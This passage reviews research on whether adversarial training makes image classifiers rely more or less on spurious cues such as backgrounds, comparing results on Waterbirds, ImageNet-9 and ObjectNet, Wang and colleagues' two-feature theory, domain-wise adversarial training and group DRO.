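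In the original study, adversarially trained ResNets scored lower on RIVAL10 than any other group of models, and the size of the perturbation budget made little difference. Moayeri and colleagues tested a larger set of models and found that scores on both RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet fell as the L2 budget grew. L∞ training lowered scores on RIVAL10 but not consistently on Salient ImageNet. They suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale when there are 1,000 classes, because a slight change in the background can make it fit another class. This explanation agrees with the linear theory, but they did not measure the scale of any feature in a photograph.

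The other tests replace backgrounds. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and has two altered test sets, one with backgrounds from other images of the same class and one with backgrounds from random classes. The difference in accuracy between the two sets shows how much a network depends on a matching background. For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed, trained a new final layer, and compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds.

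| Test | L2 models with a larger gap than standard training | L∞ models with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The accuracy gaps usually grew with the perturbation budget. On ImageNet-9, a ResNet-50 with standard training lost 9.7 percent of its accuracy when the backgrounds no longer matched the objects, and one adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9 percent. The evidence against L2 training is therefore strong, but for L∞ training the count is close to what chance would produce.

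Evidence from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects with randomized backgrounds and viewpoints, is weaker. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant share of ImageNet accuracy across the models, but accuracy on ObjectNet was a smaller share after adversarial training. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious features, because corruptions affect both object and background, while ObjectNet removes the usual link between them.

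However, a less accurate network would probably keep a smaller share of its accuracy on ObjectNet even if it relied no more on backgrounds. Suppose that every network's ratio of right to wrong answers is a fifth as high on ObjectNet as on ImageNet. A network that is 75 percent accurate on ImageNet would then be 37.5 percent accurate on ObjectNet, keeping half of its accuracy. One that is 60 percent accurate on ImageNet would fall to 23.1 percent, keeping 38 percent of its accuracy. Taori and colleagues' measure of effective robustness accounts for this effect, and on ObjectNet it was only weakly related to resistance to attack.

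In a final experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a spurious feature by tinting most CIFAR10 images from five classes red and most from the other five green. They trained networks in the standard way and attacked them on test images with the same tints. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, and the benefit was up to four times as large as on unattacked images. This supports the proposed mechanism, since a small perturbation cannot easily remove a tint that covers the whole image.

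The same mechanism is consistent with the gains on drawings and sketches, because an object's outline is a broad pattern that survives small perturbations. A stretch of blue water behind a bird is also a broad pattern that survives them.

### Separability and the strength of the correlation

The mixed results for L∞ training raise the question of when it helps. Wang and colleagues studied this with a model of two features, one core and one spurious, each of which varies around a different average for each label. Two kinds of quantity describe the data:

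- Separability, m, measures how easy a feature is to read. It is the squared distance from a feature's average for one label to the midpoint between the labels, in standard deviations. The core feature has separability m₁ and the spurious feature m₂.
- Correlation strength, ζ, is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 0.5 it carries no information, and at 1 it is never wrong.

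A linear classifier gives the spurious feature a relative weight τ. At τ = 0 it ignores the feature, and at τ = 1 it treats the feature as if it always agreed with the label. Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, supplied the analysis on which the newer paper builds, including the accuracy for each group:

accuracy = Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The plus sign applies to examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the minus sign to examples where it conflicts. The table gives the results in percent for m₁ = m₂ = 4.

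| Relative weight τ | Feature agrees | Feature conflicts | Mean of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 0.5 | 99.6 | 81.4 | 90.5 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 50.0 | 74.9 |

Raising τ from 0.5 to 1 gains 0.2 points in one group and loses 31.4 in the other. Standard training can still lead to a high τ because it averages over examples rather than groups. With these features, the best classifier for the training data has τ = 0.5 when the spurious feature matches the label in about 98.7 percent of examples.

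Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the weights do. Wang and colleagues therefore split it into two stages. They train one classifier on clean data, perturb all the data once using that classifier's gradient, and train a second classifier on the result. They compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature is no longer correlated with the label.

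Their L∞ perturbations helped when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to read than the spurious one. They hurt when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to read. The next table shows one case of each kind, using ε = 0.1 and features with a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns give percent accuracy on the balanced test data.

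| m₁ (core) | m₂ (spurious) | ζ | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 63.0 | 57.9 |

The share of each feature's average signal that the attack removes roughly explains these results. In the second row, the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the label, and FGSM removes 0.1, or a tenth. The spurious feature averages 2 when it agrees with the label and −2 when it conflicts, so its overall average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. FGSM removes 0.1 from that too, which is a quarter, so the spurious feature becomes relatively less useful. In the third row, the spurious feature averages 1.8 and loses only about 6 percent, while the core feature still loses a tenth, so the second classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

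The gains in these examples are tiny and the loss is large. At ε = 0.01, the value Wang and colleagues used in their own calculations, the loss in the third row would be about half a point and the gains about a hundredth of a point. The finding is better read as a condition under which L∞ training does no harm than as a method for removing spurious features.

L2 perturbations had no consistent benefit under any of the conditions. An L2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it most weakens the feature the first classifier relies on most, which is often the core feature.

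When Wang and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, the pattern of gains and losses matched both the theory and the two-stage experiments. They judged the match from maps of the results. All these experiments used linear classifiers on synthetic two-feature data drawn from the distributions that the theory assumes, so agreement was likely.

Wang and colleagues' conditions resemble those of Moayeri and colleagues, although scale and separability differ. Measuring a feature in smaller units increases its scale but doesn't change its separability. In Wang and colleagues' examples, every feature has the same standard deviation, so the more separable feature also has the larger scale.

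Applying the theory to Waterbirds would require knowing whether the birds or the backgrounds are easier for a network to separate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data. A developer can estimate how often a known cue agrees with the label, but has no established way to check how the cue's separability compares with that of the object being classified.

### Perturbations aimed at the background

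Another approach is to choose perturbations that can alter the misleading cue. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses realistic image edits that change a classifier's decision, then trains a new classifier on the edited images, each labeled with the class the edit was meant to produce. On Waterbirds, this beat standard training by 12 percent in worst-group accuracy and did much better than the same procedure with adversarial perturbations. The method differs from the usual form of adversarial training because the labels change along with the images, but the comparison suggests that realistic changes are more useful here than small arbitrary ones.

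Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, kept small perturbations but made many images share them. Their method, domain-wise adversarial training, needs training data sorted into domains, such as photographs taken on grass and photographs taken on snow. For each domain e it looks for a single perturbation:

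δₑ = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximizes the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) over domain e

Each training iteration takes a batch from one domain and moves that domain's perturbation one gradient step to increase the loss, within the budget. It then adds the perturbation to every image in the batch and updates the network's weights.

A perturbation shared by all images in a domain can't exploit features whose gradients cancel out across those images. For example, if two images have loss gradients of (1, 2) and (1, −2), attacking each separately can use both features, but a shared perturbation can use only the first because the average gradient is (1, 0). Xin and colleagues argue that images in a domain have mostly background in common, while the shapes and textures of the objects differ and largely cancel out. A shared perturbation should therefore disturb the background and leave the objects alone.

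The table compares the method's accuracy, in percent, with that of invariant risk minimization (IRM) on four datasets. IRM is designed to find features that have the same relation to the label in every domain. In the coloured digits dataset, colour is a misleading cue. NICO shows objects in varying contexts, PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera sites.

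| Training method | Coloured digits | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per image | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, one perturbation for all domains | 58.7 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 41.9 |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per domain | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |
| IRM | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |

Ordinary adversarial training did slightly worse than standard training on the two datasets with misleading cues, coloured digits and NICO. Domain-wise training was at least as good as standard training on all four datasets, but outside the coloured digits its advantage was half a point or less. On NICO, this advantage was well within the variation between runs.

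The gain of almost 10 points on the coloured digits depends on labelled data from the test domain, which a developer would not have. Xin and colleagues used this data to choose the settings for that dataset, including the perturbation budget. When they used data from the training domains instead, average accuracy was 52.1 percent with domain-wise training and 52.0 percent with standard training. In the domain where the colour cue is reversed, accuracy was 10.2 percent with domain-wise training and 10.0 percent with standard training, so both networks were still following colour. Even with the settings chosen on test data, domain-wise training reached only 47.5 percent in that domain, below the 50 percent expected by chance with two labels.

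Domain-wise training also works with a single domain, where it applies one perturbation to the whole dataset. Xin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs with backgrounds from the same class and tested them with random backgrounds. Domain-wise training reached 72.6 percent accuracy, compared with 71.9 for standard training. They also used Volpi and colleagues' test, which trains on MNIST and tests on four other digit collections, and average accuracy rose from 49.3 to 52.1 percent. The largest gain, 4.4 points, was on USPS, the one collection where Volpi and colleagues' method had done slightly worse than standard training.

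### What the developer has to know

A perturbation shared across a domain can help reduce a model's reliance on image backgrounds only if the domains are divided by background. Waterbirds mixes land and water backgrounds in one training set, so a developer would first have to sort the images by background. Xin and colleagues did not test their method on Waterbirds.

Once those labels exist, group DRO is a more direct method. It minimizes the loss on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background currently has the highest loss. This prepares the network for any mixture of the four groups, including one in which half the waterbirds are on land. Sagawa and colleagues developed group DRO for deep networks, and Kim and colleagues used a similar approach for groups in tabular data.

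Group DRO needs strong regularization, meaning limits on how closely the network fits its training data. A large network can classify every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, which brings even the worst group's training loss close to zero. Without extra regularization, group DRO reached 76.9 percent accuracy on the worst group of test images. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, that figure rose to 86.0 percent, and average accuracy was 93.2 percent. Standard training, also stopped early, reached 6.7 percent on the worst group because it learns the common combinations of bird and background first.

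The groups also have to capture the misleading cue. Grouping photographs by camera, for example, is less useful than grouping them by the part of the scene that the network mistakes for the animal. In Xin and colleagues' comparison, group DRO raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 58.5 to 61.2 percent but did worse than standard training on the other three datasets, including Terra Incognita, where accuracy fell from 42.6 to 36.8 percent.
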